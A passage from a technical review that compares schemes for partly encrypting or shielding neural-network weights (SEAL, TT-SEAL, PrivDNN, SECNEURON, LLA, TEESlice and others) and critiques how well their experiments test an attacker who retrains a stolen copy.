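These results differ sharply from SEAL's, where an attacker who held half of most layers gained almost nothing. The attacker in *DeepSteal* also froze the weights it knew exactly, so freezing does not always ruin an attack. But the leaked weights were not specifically the small ones, the leak included the first and last layers, and it revealed the signs of most of the weights whose exact values stayed hidden. Any of these could explain the different results, and the experiments do not separate their effects. They do suggest that a scheme should hide the signs of its encrypted weights as well as their sizes.

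With a smaller leak, using more information made the attack less effective. When the attacker knew the first bits of roughly half the weights, the copy of ResNet-18 reached 77.0 per cent using only those bits and 75.9 per cent using everything known. The researchers attribute this to the strict constraints on the better-known weights. Zuo and colleagues similarly remarked that fixed weights can hinder retraining, and this result suggests that the problem is worst when much of the network is still unknown.

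*DeepSteal* also gives a reason to distrust low black-box baselines. Its attack reached 90.35 per cent accuracy on the WideResNet-28 classifier, but MixMatch, a training method that learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, reached 93.2 per cent without any leaked weights. The true black-box baseline on CIFAR-10 may therefore be close to the victim's own accuracy for an adversary with enough unlabelled images, in which case even full encryption would protect little. SEAL's 75 per cent baseline is probably low because of a weak training method as well as a lack of information.

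### Compressed networks

The fraction that passes SEAL's test also depends on how the network stores its weights. *TT-SEAL* (Min, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) applied SEAL's rule to two versions of ResNet-18, using a similar attack on CIFAR-10. For the ordinary (dense) version, encrypting about 50 per cent was enough to bring the copy down to the black-box level, which agrees with the original result. For the compressed version, the copy was still better than the black-box one with more than 90 per cent encrypted.

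The compression method is tensor-train decomposition. It replaces a layer's large table of weights with several smaller tables, called cores. To reproduce any one of the original weights, the chip takes a small matrix from each core and multiplies them together:

W(i₁, i₂, …, i_d) ≈ G₁[i₁] G₂[i₂] … G_d[i_d].

Here the indices i₁ to i_d give the weight's position in the original table, and G₁ to G_d are the cores. The chip stores only the cores, which contain 1.83 million numbers in total for the compressed ResNet-18.

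Min and colleagues attribute the failure to redundancy. In a dense network, many weights carry overlapping information, so the readable ones may add little to what the attacker can learn from queries. Compression removes the overlap, so each remaining number carries more information, and even a small readable part can reveal important structure.

Their own remedy suggests that this is only part of the explanation. It brought the copy down to roughly the black-box level while leaving more than 95 per cent of the same compressed network readable, which would be impossible if almost any readable part revealed the model. How SEAL chose what to encrypt was probably a large part of the problem. Each number in a core helps determine many of the original weights, so encrypting the right core can scramble a whole layer, but ranking by size may not find that core.

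The remedy, TT-SEAL, encrypts whole cores and chooses them in three steps:

1. Give each core an importance score. The score measures how strongly the network's loss and its outputs respond to small changes in the core, averaged over a set of validation images and adjusted for the typical size of the cores in that layer.
2. Encrypt the cores in order, starting with the least important, and train substitute models to find the point at which the copy is no more than 3 percentage points better than the black-box copy. The total score of the encrypted cores at that point becomes the target.
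3. From all the sets of cores that reach the target score, pick the one with the fewest numbers to encrypt.

The third step works because some small cores have high scores. It assumes that two sets with the same total score protect the model equally well, which the scores do not guarantee. The researchers tested the method on three compressed networks running on a prototype chip. The first convolution layer and the final layer stayed fully encrypted, even in the white-box tests.

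| | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the compressed network | 1.83 million | 447,000 | 1.51 million |
| Encrypted fraction | 4.89% | 15.92% | 6.46% |
| Decryption's share of running time, full encryption | 58% | 41.8% | 39% |
| Decryption's share of running time, TT-SEAL | 2.76% | 6.15% | 2.42% |

Min and colleagues measured protection mainly by how often adversarial examples made with the copy fooled the victim. For ResNet-18, when the changes to the image were small and any wrong answer counted as a success, the examples succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time with the white-box copy, 13.82 per cent with TT-SEAL and 13.83 per cent with the black-box copy. TT-SEAL stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the black-box result across all the networks and settings in the main comparison. The VGG-16 results are less informative because even white-box examples fooled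 the victim only 15.02 per cent of the time under the same conditions, which left little for encryption to prevent.

The results hold only for the attack that set the target. The attacker began with 5,000 images, expanded them to 45,000 and trained for 10 passes after each expansion. The researchers also tried seven other ways of making adversarial examples, but always from a copy trained this way, so they did not test better retraining. In ResNet-18, TT-SEAL hides only 89,685 numbers, about two for each of the attacker's labelled images, whereas SEAL hides millions in the dense version. With so few numbers missing under TT-SEAL, a more careful attacker might well recover much more. The 3-point allowance would also permit some leakage, a recovered share of 0.16 with baselines like those in SEAL's test.

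### Choosing individual weights by their effect

*Probabilistic Selective Encryption of Convolutional Neural Networks for Hierarchical Services* (Tian, Zhou and Duan, 2021) also chooses weights by their effect on the output, but it picks individual weights in a dense network. For each training image, the method looks for small sets of weights whose removal does the most damage. It then encrypts the weights that appear in those sets most often. On VGG19, encrypting 8 per cent of the weights in four convolution layers cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.24 per cent to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing. The best of four simpler selection rules had to encrypt 40 per cent to do the same. In a standard VGG19, those four layers hold about 1.5 million of the 20 million convolution weights, so the method encrypts about 0.6 per cent of all convolution weights.

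The retraining tests are much less convincing than that removal test. Tian and colleagues encrypted 10 per cent of the same four layers and gave the attacker a tenth of the training data, which totals 30,000 images according to the supplement. They assumed that the attacker did not know which weights were encrypted, because the scheme makes encrypted values match the normal spread of weights in each layer. One attacker retrained one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and brought accuracy back to 55.15 per cent. A second attacker guessed the encrypted positions from another VGG19, retrained only those, and reached 39.14 per cent.

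The scheme is meant for selling different levels of accuracy to different customers. Tian and colleagues count both attacks as failures because neither reached the 65.41 per cent accuracy that the cheapest key unlocks, but they report no black-box baseline. In *DeepSteal*, a VGG-11 trained on 4,096 images without any of the victim's weights reached 70.9 per cent. The network and the number of images differ, but the comparison suggests that an attacker who discarded VGG19's readable weights and trained from scratch might have beaten both attacks.

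## Encrypting or locking chosen neurons

Some schemes protect whole neurons instead of individual weights. They either encrypt all of a neuron's weights or leave the weights readable and make the neuron's output wrong unless the chip holds a secret key. In a convolution layer, a filter is the counterpart of a neuron: the set of kernels that produces one output channel. Most of these schemes can disable a model for someone who runs it unmodified. Only PrivDNN, from 2024, was tested against retraining with a baseline for comparison, and the attacker in that test often regained more than 70 per cent of the possible advantage.

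### Flipping signs with a secret key

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposed HPNN (hardware-protected neural network), which gives each protected neuron a secret key bit. If the bit is 0, the chip applies the neuron's activation function f to its weighted sum z, and if the bit is 1, the chip computes f(−z) instead. The designer picks the key before training and trains the network with these sign flips in place, so the finished weights work properly only with that key. All the weights can then be public, because only the key has to stay secret.

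Chakraborty and colleagues describe HPNN as robust to fine-tuning. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) quotes the HPNN paper's result that an adversary with 10 per cent of the training data reached 82.43 per cent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53 per cent on CIFAR-10. Those figures come without a black-box baseline. In the tests of SEAL and *DeepSteal*, attackers with 4,000 to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and none of the victim's weights reached between 71 and 75 per cent. Because the networks differ, this comparison doesn't show how much HPNN's public weights helped its attacker.

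Deep-Lock encrypts every weight, using the substitution table from the AES cipher. When Alam and colleagues fine-tuned the encrypted networks on 10 per cent of the training data, accuracy never rose above guessing, which they present as an advantage over HPNN. But an adversary who discarded the encrypted weights and trained from scratch on the same images would do much better than guessing. The experiment shows that encrypted weights are a terrible starting point for training, but it provides little evidence about how well the model is protected.

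A more basic weakness of HPNN is that flipping the sign of z is the same as reversing the sign of every weight coming into the neuron, along with its bias (a constant added to the sum). An adversary who works out the key bits therefore has the exact model. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents an attack that combines algebra with training to extract HPNN's key a little at a time from the network's inputs and outputs.

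In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested sign flips on language models. They replaced each unknown key bit with an adjustable number between −1 and 1, trained those numbers until the model's outputs matched those of a working copy, and read each bit from the sign of its trained number. For one model with about 4 billion weights, this recovered every key bit under several settings. They also found that using the wrong key with HPNN usually made language models only slightly worse. So HPNN mostly fails the removal test on language models, and it can also fail the exact-recovery test.

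### Partially oblivious inference

In *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*, Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022) consider a cloud server that runs a model under homomorphic encryption, without being able to read the customer's data or the owner's weights. They propose leaving some weights readable because, at the smallest setting they measured, multiplying two encrypted numbers took about 19 times as long as multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

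The encryption packs many numbers into one ciphertext, so the owner must hide or reveal each packed group as a whole. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives all the layer's inputs, the simplest packing groups all of one neuron's incoming weights together. In convolution layers, the owner can choose more freely.

They define the attacker's advantage as

advantage = ACC_L − ACC_∅,

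where L is the set of revealed weights, ACC_L is the accuracy of the model the attacker builds with them, and ACC_∅ is the accuracy of the model the attacker builds when every weight is encrypted. A scheme is λ-secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage greater than λ. This is the top line of the recovered share, and it is a sound definition because it covers attackers who retrain.

The experiments test a much weaker attacker, who has enough images to check accuracy but too few to train or fine-tune a model. This attacker replaces each hidden value with zero, the average of the layer's known weights, or a random number from one of two distributions. The table shows the accuracy of the best of these four methods. The owner hides all the biases in every row except the first, and chooses which weights to hide either at random or by largest average size.

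| | MNIST, random | MNIST, largest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 99.0% | 98.8% | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Biases only | 98.9% | 98.6% | 57.9% | 38.0% |
| 10% of weights | 98.2% | 89.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% |
| 20% of weights | 95.4% | 87.7% | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| 30% of weights | 93.6% | 77.2% | 11.2% | 11.8% |

Rizomiliotis and colleagues conclude that the owner of the CIFAR-10 network can reveal 80 per cent of its weights with practically no effect on security. That overstates the security even against this attacker, who still has an advantage of about 9 points with the better selection rule and 18 with the other. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network works almost as well without the hidden weights.

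The CIFAR-10 network has fewer than 600 biases in its convolution and fully connected layers, yet the row for biases shows that hiding them alone cut accuracy by 23 points in one network and 42 in the other. Someone with a modest set of labelled images could probably relearn so few numbers. The selection rule makes no difference when the owner hides no weights, so the gap between the two networks shows how much results vary from one training run to the next. The apparent benefit of hiding the largest weights may therefore be partly due to chance.

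The scheme should pass the exact-recovery test because the server handles only encrypted inputs and results, so it has no equations to solve. Once the owner hides about 30 per cent of the weights, the scheme passes the removal test on CIFAR-10 but fails it on MNIST. Nobody has run the retraining test on it.

### PrivDNN's search for core neurons

*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reverses the arrangement. The customer, perhaps a hospital that cannot share patient images, runs the model on its own computer. The owner encrypts a few "core" neurons homomorphically, usually in the first two convolution layers, and sends the rest unencrypted. The customer computes the core neurons' results in encrypted form, multiplies them by a random number to disguise them, and sends them to the owner to decrypt. The customer then divides the decrypted results by that number and runs the remaining layers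 normally.

An encrypted result cannot feed into a readable neuron, so the design cuts those connections, which can cost a little accuracy. Four accuracies describe the outcome:

- A_o is the accuracy of the original model.
- A_s is the accuracy an authorised customer gets.
- A_r is the accuracy of the readable remainder as it stands, with the core neurons missing.
- A_rec is the accuracy after an attacker has retrained the remainder.

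The owner wants A_s high and A_r low, for a fixed number of encrypted neurons. Checking every combination is impossible in a large network: there are about 3.8 × 10³² ways to pick 20 of the 64 filters in each of the first two layers of VGG16. Ren and colleagues instead rate each candidate set by

s = σ((A_s − A_r) / 5) − σ(A_o − A_s),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and the accuracies are in percentage points. Their greedy search tries adding each neuron in a layer in turn, keeps the one that gives the best score, and repeats until it has used up the layer's allowance. Then it moves on to the next layer. On small networks, where they could check every combination, it found the best set in 13 of 18 cases and came close in the others.

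A faster method runs a standard pruning algorithm, which ranks filters by how dispensable they are, and encrypts the filters that the algorithm would keep. This takes seconds but can select the wrong filters. With one filter encrypted in each of the first two layers of a small MNIST network, the greedy search gave an accuracy of 99.30 per cent for authorised users and 95.66 per cent for the network without the encrypted filters. A pruning algorithm that ranks filters by the size of their weights gave 98.50 and 98.46 per cent, so an authorised customer gained only 0.04 points over someone who ignored the encrypted filters and did no retraining. A combined method uses pruning to shortlist twice as many filters as needed, then searches the shortlist greedily.

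The greedy search did more damage when more filters were encrypted. With two filters hidden in the first layer and four in the second, its choice cut the remainder's accuracy to 82.24 per cent, while the size-based choice left it at 92.34. Both results are far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and the scoring formula helps explain why. Once A_r is 20 points below A_s, the first term is 0.982 out of a possible 1, so a further fall in A_r can add at most 0.018. Losing 0.1 points of authorised accuracy lowers the score by about 0.025. Beyond that point, a tiny gain in authorised accuracy therefore raises the score more than making the remainder useless would. The search also doesn't take A_rec into account.

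### Retraining PrivDNN

In their recovery attack, Ren and colleagues reset the missing weights and retrained with 100 to 1,000 labelled images. They report that training the whole network always worked better than freezing the known weights. This supports the suspicion that SEAL's attack, which froze the known weights, was weaker than it could have been.

They also trained networks from scratch on the same images as a baseline for an attacker with no weights and no queries. The table shows the results with 1,000 images. EMNIST contains handwritten letters. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, an answer counts as correct if the right category is among the model's top five.

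| | Filters hidden in first two layers | Authorised | Remainder as it stands | After retraining | From scratch | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (LeNet-5) | 3 of 30 | 93.0% | 81.4% | 89.8% | 68.5% | 0.87 |
| EMNIST (LeNet-5) | 6 of 30 | 92.9% | 63.8% | 86.1% | 68.5% | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG16) | 50% | 90.8% | 55.9% | 83.6% | 49.9% | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG16) | 75% | 90.5% | 24.9% | 58.2% | 49.9% | 0.20 |
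| Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet18) | 50% | 72.0% | 45.7% | 66.2% | 10.1% | 0.91 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet18) | 75% | 72.0% | 26.8% | 61.9% | 10.1% | 0.84 |

Training on 1,000 Tiny-ImageNet images gave 10 per cent accuracy without the readable weights and 62 to 66 per cent with them, so the protection clearly failed the retraining test. The results on MNIST and the German traffic signs are less informative because a network trained from scratch already scored over 91 per cent. Ren and colleagues call the protected networks "relatively resilient", arguing that the last few points of accuracy are the hardest to gain and so the most valuable. Those points may matter to a firm selling the best classifier on the market.

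The one encouraging figure is the 0.20 for CIFAR-10, where the owner hid 75 per cent of the filters in two layers. Those filters hold only about 0.2 per cent of VGG16's convolution weights, so very little encryption would be needed if this protection worked against better attacks, but there is reason to doubt that it would. When the owner hid both layers completely, retraining reached only 5.42 per cent on the traffic signs, although a network trained from scratch on the same images scored 91.45. A competent attacker would never do so much worse than training from scratch. The attack trained the selected neurons at a tenth of the normal learning rate, which is a poor choice if, as seems likely, those were the neurons it had just reset.

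A paying customer also has more to work with than 1,000 labelled images, because they can run the model on any number of images, keep the answers, and see the decrypted output of the core neurons in the second layer. The encrypted part of the network applies squaring between layers, so each of those outputs is a quadratic function of the input pixels. With enough images, the customer could estimate its coefficients by ordinary regression and so build a replacement for the core neurons without knowing their individual weights. Ren and colleagues do not test this.

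PrivDNN does consider a customer who cheats by sending the encrypted weights to the owner for decryption. Its defence is an extra layer, partly kept by the owner, that blends the decrypted numbers before the customer receives them. The blending is linear, so it would not obviously stop the regression. PrivDNN's protection against exact recovery is therefore doubtful whenever the customer is the adversary, even though the encryption is sound.

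### Selling a language model one ability at a time

*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) encrypts a language model so that different users can unlock different abilities. A hospital might receive the keys for medical questions but not for writing code. Everyone downloads the same encrypted file, and the developer changes a user's permissions by sending a new key of a few hundred bytes.

The scheme works on the feed-forward part of each block, where a neuron has a set of incoming weights, a bias and a set of outgoing weights. To find the neurons that matter for a task t, the developer runs sample text from the task through the model and records I(t, n), the average size of neuron n's output. The neuron's score for that task is

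S(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ × (the largest I(t′, n) for any other task t′).

The second term penalises neurons that are active in several tasks, which moves them down the ranking. For each task, the developer lists neurons from the top of the ranking until their scores add up to a set share of the total. Some neurons still end up on more than one list. These get a separate key, which goes to anyone authorised for any of those tasks. Neurons on no list share a key that every authorised user receives. The user's software deletes the neurons it cannot decrypt, about 12 per cent of the feed-forward neurons when the developer withholds a single task.

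Wang and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of next tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicts correctly. A user with no keys gets 0 per cent on every task. In OPT-6.7b, a public model with 6.7 billion weights, withholding the health task cut accuracy on medical text from 47.21 to 25.66 per cent and barely changed the other four tasks. The separation was less clean in the larger Gemma-2-27b, where withholding the health and code tasks cut accuracy on code from 81.99 to only 50.75 per cent, well above the 25 per cent limit claimed in the paper's summary. The researchers argue that a model can still predict many tokens correctly after losing the ability to write meaningful code, and they show an example.

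These are all removal tests. The paper's only fine-tuning experiment comes before the scheme is applied. It shows that models specialised for code or stories keep their other abilities, which the paper uses to argue that developers need encryption. None of the experiments tests whether a user could regain a withheld task by fine-tuning the partly decrypted model. Wang and colleagues say that regaining one would mean searching 2¹²⁸ possible keys, but that applies only to recovering the original neurons. A user authorised for stories already has a fluent language model with most of its neurons intact, and medical text and computer code to train it on are easy to find. The scheme's resistance to fine-tuning, the obvious attack, is unknown.

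The encryption may also have a flaw. It uses AES in counter mode, which turns a key and a counter into a stream of random-looking bytes that it combines with the weights. Encrypting two pieces of data with the same stretch of the stream reveals how they differ. The published procedure starts the counter at the neuron's index, and one neuron's weights use hundreds of counter values, so neighbouring neurons with the same key would share most of their stream. An implementation could avoid this by spacing the counters out. If it doesn't, an adversary with a similar public model might be able to recover encrypted weights without any key, and the scheme would fail the exact-recovery test.

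### Shuffling the neurons behind the outliers

LLA again puts a secret key in the chip and leaves every stored number public. Hiding random neurons does little to a large language model, so Li and colleagues look for the neurons that produce its rare, extremely large values, the same kind of outliers that make super weights important. They run random inputs through the first block in which the outliers appear and mark the output positions whose average size is more than five times the mean. They then score each neuron by its usual output multiplied by the size of its weights leading to those positions, and protect the top-scoring neurons, between 256 and 8,192 of them.

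The lock shuffles the outputs of the protected neurons in groups of 16. Shuffling alone would be weak, because a few neurons matter far more than the rest, and an adversary could find those few and try every order. Li and colleagues therefore mix the values first, so that each one carries a little of every protected neuron. In matrix form, the block computes

Y = f(X W_up P) R K (Kᵀ Rᵀ Pᵀ W_down).

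Here X is the input, and W_up and W_down are the block's two weight matrices. P moves the protected neurons to the front, R mixes them and K shuffles them. P, R and K each cancel out when multiplied by their transposes, marked ᵀ, so the result is the same as in the original model. The owner publishes the product in the last brackets as a single matrix, and only a chip with the key can apply K. A 7,168-bit key adds less than 0.1 per cent to the computation.

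On four language models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, a wrong key made the model unusable in every configuration, so LLA passes the removal test that HPNN mostly failed. The strongest attack aimed at exact recovery adjusted an approximate version of the shuffle until the model's outputs matched a working copy's. It put at most 86 per cent of the protected neurons back in their places when there were 256, and at most 38 per cent when there were 8,192. Each attempt had two hours on one workstation graphics card, which is very little computing time for stealing a language model, so the result is promising but far from conclusive.

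Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning with a wrong key could take more resources than training from scratch, but they did not test this. The claim is hard to believe for a lock this small. In the 4-billion-weight model, 256 protected neurons correspond to 256 rows of one table, or about 786,000 weights, and the model's other weights are correct. An adversary could discard those rows and train new ones to reproduce the working copy's answers. Even 8,192 protected neurons correspond to only about 25 million weights, roughly 0.6 per cent of the model. Switching off the whole block, as Karamat and colleagues did to repair a flipped bit, is less likely to work, because LLA is designed to protect a block that later blocks depend on. But Li and colleagues concede that an adversary with enough computing power could use distillation to replace the protected block entirely.

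## Attacking partly shielded models with a public pre-trained model

Most of the attackers described so far replaced a model's missing weights with random numbers and then trained the model. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker the public model from which the target model had been fine-tuned. They tested five schemes that keep part of a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and run the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. In most cases the attacker regained at least 80 per cent of the advantage that shielding the whole model would have removed. The fraction of the model that had to be shielded for safety varied across networks and datasets.

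### Five schemes under one attack

Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published designs into five groups and tested one from each, using the settings in its own paper:

- **DarkneTZ** shields the last layer, which turns the network's final features into a choice of class.
- **Serdab** shields the first four layers.
- **Magnitude** shields the largest 1 per cent of the weights.
- **SOTER** shields a random 20 per cent of the layers and multiplies the others by a secret number.
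- **ShadowNet** leaves every convolution layer outside the TEE but disguises it by adding noise to the filters and shuffling them. Only the non-linear functions between layers, which contain no weights, stay inside.

Some of these schemes had other purposes, so their results here show only that they are poor defences against model theft. According to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, Serdab's designers wanted to hide a user's input from a cloud server, and DarkneTZ's designers tested it against membership inference, or working out whether a particular record was in the training data.

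The attacker copies the exposed weights into the public model, so only the hidden positions keep the public values. The attacker then trains this model on the victim's answers, using a number of queries less than 1 per cent of the training set's size. ShadowNet disguises the exposed weights, so the attacker has to undo the disguise before copying them. The black-box attacker starts from the same public model and uses the same number of queries.

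The main experiments covered three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG16) and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) and UTKFace (faces labelled with one of four races). On CIFAR-10, the unprotected ResNet-18 was 95.91 per cent accurate and the black-box copy was 19.88 per cent accurate. When Magnitude hid the largest 1 per cent of the weights, the copy reached 89.92 per cent, so the recovered share was (89.92 − 19.88) ÷ (95.91 − 19.88), or 0.92.

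| | Copy's accuracy (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Recovered share in that case | Average accuracy relative to black-box (12 cases) | Average recovered share (12 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | 87.55% | 0.89 | 3.92× | 0.90 |
| Serdab | 93.94% | 0.97 | 4.03× | 0.90 |
| Magnitude | 89.92% | 0.92 | 3.91× | 0.85 |
| SOTER | 92.61% | 0.96 | 3.76× | 0.79 |
| ShadowNet | 91.58% | 0.94 | 4.28× | 0.89 |
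| No protection | 95.91% | 1 | 4.28× | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues report the relative accuracies, and the recovered shares follow from their results for each case. Their average for ShadowNet looks like a mistake, because the 12 individual results average 3.98. Relative accuracy depends heavily on the black-box baseline. A perfect copy of VGG16 scores 6.4 times the black-box result on CIFAR-10 but only twice on UTKFace, so the recovered share is a fairer measure. By that measure SOTER gave the best protection, mainly because of two AlexNet cases in which the share was 0.36 and 0.25.

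The black-box copies were very poor. White faces make up about 46 per cent of the UTKFace images used, so labelling every face white would have been about as accurate as most of the black-box copies, which scored between 45 and 49 per cent. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent, two larger networks in the extended study reached 10.90 and 12.07 per cent. A better training method would probably have raised their accuracy, but the schemes would still have failed. If the black-box copy of ResNet-18 had reached 60 per cent on CIFAR-10, Magnitude's recovered share would still have been 0.83.

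### Why public values are good guesses

The victim's weights are P + D, where P is the public model's weights and D is the changes that fine-tuning made to them. An attacker who fills the hidden positions with random numbers has to relearn P + D in each one, while an attacker who fills them with the public values is missing only D, which is usually small compared with P.

The attack on ShadowNet provides direct evidence that fine-tuning changes weights only slightly. Several disguised filters share the same noise, so subtracting one from another cancels it. This let Zhang and colleagues recover the original filters, but in the wrong order. They then matched each filter to the most similar one in the same layer of the public model, which restored more than 95 per cent of them to the right place. The matching could not have worked so well if fine-tuning had changed the filters much. *MirageNet*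 (2026) likewise reports that the similarity between public and private weights helps adversaries identify disguised ones. Later attacks, such as *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), target newer disguises.

The small size of the changes made by fine-tuning cannot alone explain the results, because the black-box attacker also had the public model and did badly. An attacker who can see the exposed weights can compare them with the public model to find how fine-tuning changed them. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on private data alters every layer, so the weights a scheme leaves outside the TEE carry some of what the model learned. A scheme that hides 1 per cent of the weights exposes the changes in the other 99 per cent.

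Unlike the other layers, the last layer often has no public counterpart. For example, a public model trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object cannot supply the last layer of a ten-class model. But in a ten-class ResNet-18, that layer has only 5,130 of about 11 million weights. The attacker already has the victim's features and only needs to learn to sort them into ten classes, which takes few examples. That probably explains why DarkneTZ did little to stop the attack.

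Zhang and colleagues say that the original tests of DarkneTZ and Magnitude found them effective because the attackers did not start from a pre-trained model. SEAL's finding that hiding 50 per cent of each layer was enough also came from tests in which the attacker started the hidden weights at random. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model-stealing research, recommends that papers state whether the attacker has a pre-trained model. It notes that such a model can give a significant advantage over training from scratch, for example when it and the victim were pre-trained on the same data.

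### The search for a safe fraction

A designer could respond by moving more of the model into the TEE. Zhang and colleagues looked for the cheapest setting C that satisfies

|Risk(C) − Risk(full protection)| < Δ,

where Risk is the accuracy of the attacker's copy and Δ is the leakage the designer will tolerate. They measured cost as the share of the model's additions and multiplications that the TEE has to perform. For Magnitude they tried hiding 0, 1, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent of the weights. For schemes that hide the first or last layers, they added layers one group at a time.

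The share of computation that the TEE had to do to match full protection varied widely. When the last layers of AlexNet were shielded, it was 100 per cent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but 39.44 per cent on STL-10 and UTKFace. The next table shows the share for Magnitude, including on the two larger networks.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.18% | 90.58% | 100% | 71.82% |
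| ResNet-18 | 100% | 94.71% | 100% | 61.48% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 87.43% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 20.35% | 94.96% | 100% | 5.22% |
| VGG19 | 100% | 67.68% | 100% | 67.98% |

Over the three main networks, the average was 90.60 per cent for Magnitude, 82.13 for the last layers, 94.88 for the first layers and 95.42 for random layers. These figures somewhat overstate what a designer who can accept a little leakage needs, because they mark the point at which the copy is about as poor as the black-box one. The steps are also coarse, so 100 per cent for Magnitude means only that hiding 90 per cent of the weights was not enough.

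The two low figures for ResNet-34 are suspect. With only 1 per cent of the weights hidden, the attacker's copy reached 14.31 per cent on CIFAR-10, barely above the black-box copy's 12.07. But the same attack on this network reached 74.68 per cent on the harder CIFAR-100, a recovered share of 0.90. The CIFAR-10 result therefore looks more like a failed training run than evidence of a strong defence, and a real attacker would try again with different settings.

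The amount of computation a scheme shields also doesn't reliably show how many weights it hides, because a convolution layer reuses each weight at many positions in the image, and later layers usually have more weights but fewer positions. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *TensorShield* that shielding four deep layers of a ResNet-18 hid over 85 per cent of its weights but still failed to protect it on CIFAR-100.

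The amount of shielding needed also depends on what the designer wants to protect. Shielding the last layers stopped membership inference with an average of 16.51 per cent of the computation in the TEE, but stopping model theft this way required about five times as much.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a designer cannot predict a safe setting and would have to test each combination of model and dataset, which would take a prohibitive amount of work. The work is less of an obstacle for a firm with one small classifier, which could simulate the attack at each of Magnitude's eight settings. The greater difficulty is that a setting that is safe against the simulated attack may not be safe against a real adversary with a better attack.

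### Hiding what the public model lacks

TensorShield accepts the need to test each model and tries to choose the hidden part better. It works with tensors, which are the separate weight tables that make up a network, and gives each a score with two factors:

score = (average contribution to reducing the training loss) × (1 − similarity to the public model).

Sun and colleagues measure similarity by comparing heat maps for the same tensor in the private and public models. The heat maps show which image regions most influence each model's decision. An important tensor still gets a low score if it behaves much as it does in the public model, because the attacker can download a good substitute. The first factor, the tensor's importance, is averaged over its weights so that large tensors do not rank highly just because of their size.

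The designer hides the highest-scoring tensors, simulates an attack, and hides more tensors until the attack's copy is no more than one percentage point better than the black-box copy. To save time, the designer judges each simulation by how fast the loss falls in the first 20 or so training passes instead of running all 100. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, hiding about 8 per cent of the weights was enough. Zhang and colleagues had found that Magnitude needed the TEE to do 94.71 per cent of the computation on the same network and dataset.

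This suggests that which weights are hidden matters at least as much as what fraction, as TT-SEAL also found for compressed networks. But the two studies are not directly comparable. Sun and colleagues protected a ResNet-18 that was only 60.72 per cent accurate, against 81.63 per cent for the one in the earlier benchmark, so an attacker had less accuracy to recover. They also used the same kind of attack to choose the hidden weights and to test the protection, as Min and colleagues did with TT-SEAL.

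### TEESlice trains only the hidden part

TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues propose as their own solution, avoids having to guess which weights carry private information. The other schemes fine-tune the whole model and then divide it. TEESlice divides the model before training and lets only the part inside the TEE learn from private data:

1. Take a public model as the backbone and leave its weights unchanged.
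2. Add small private layers, called slices, that connect nearby backbone layers. Each slice is 18 times smaller than a backbone layer, and its output is multiplied by an importance factor α.
3. Train the slices and the factors on the private data, with a penalty for complexity.
4. Remove the slices whose α is below 0.05. Then keep removing the least important ones and retraining, as long as accuracy stays above 99 per cent of the original model's.
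5. Run the slices and the non-linear functions in the TEE, and the rest of the backbone on the graphics processor.

The graphics processor must not see the true numbers that pass between the two parts, or an adversary could use them to solve for the hidden weights. The TEE therefore adds a random mask r to each input h before sending it out. The backbone layer g is linear, so the TEE can remove the mask's effect from the result:

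g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h).

The arithmetic uses integers modulo a large prime, which makes the masked input look random. The TEE also checks the processor's work. For a layer with input h and weights W, it multiplies the processor's output, hᵀW, by a random vector s and compares the result with hᵀ(Ws), using a value of Ws it computed in advance.

Across the 12 main cases, the TEE did an average of 4.95 per cent of the original model's computation, and the attackers' copies were 1.23 times as accurate as the black-box copies. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the copy reached 31.40 per cent accuracy, a recovered share of 0.15. This result probably reflects the copy's structure more than leakage from the backbone, which contains nothing private. An attacker who used the plain backbone reached 25.63 per cent, and one who used the victim's original architecture reached 17.33 per cent. Zhang and colleagues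 also gave attackers up to 30,000 queries on CIFAR-100 and found no statistically significant difference from full protection.

The design argument is stronger evidence than these tests. Anyone can download the backbone, so an adversary learns nothing about the private data from seeing it. The pattern of slices left after pruning depends on that data, but it reveals far less than the weights would.

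### Accuracy, speed and language models

TEESlice preserves accuracy only on average, although Zhang and colleagues say that it causes no loss. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from 79.94 to 76.79 per cent and that of ResNet-34 from 81.00 to 76.53, well beyond the 1 per cent tolerance in the pruning step. Gains on other networks offset these losses. VGG16, for example, rose from 91.62 to 93.06 per cent on CIFAR-10.

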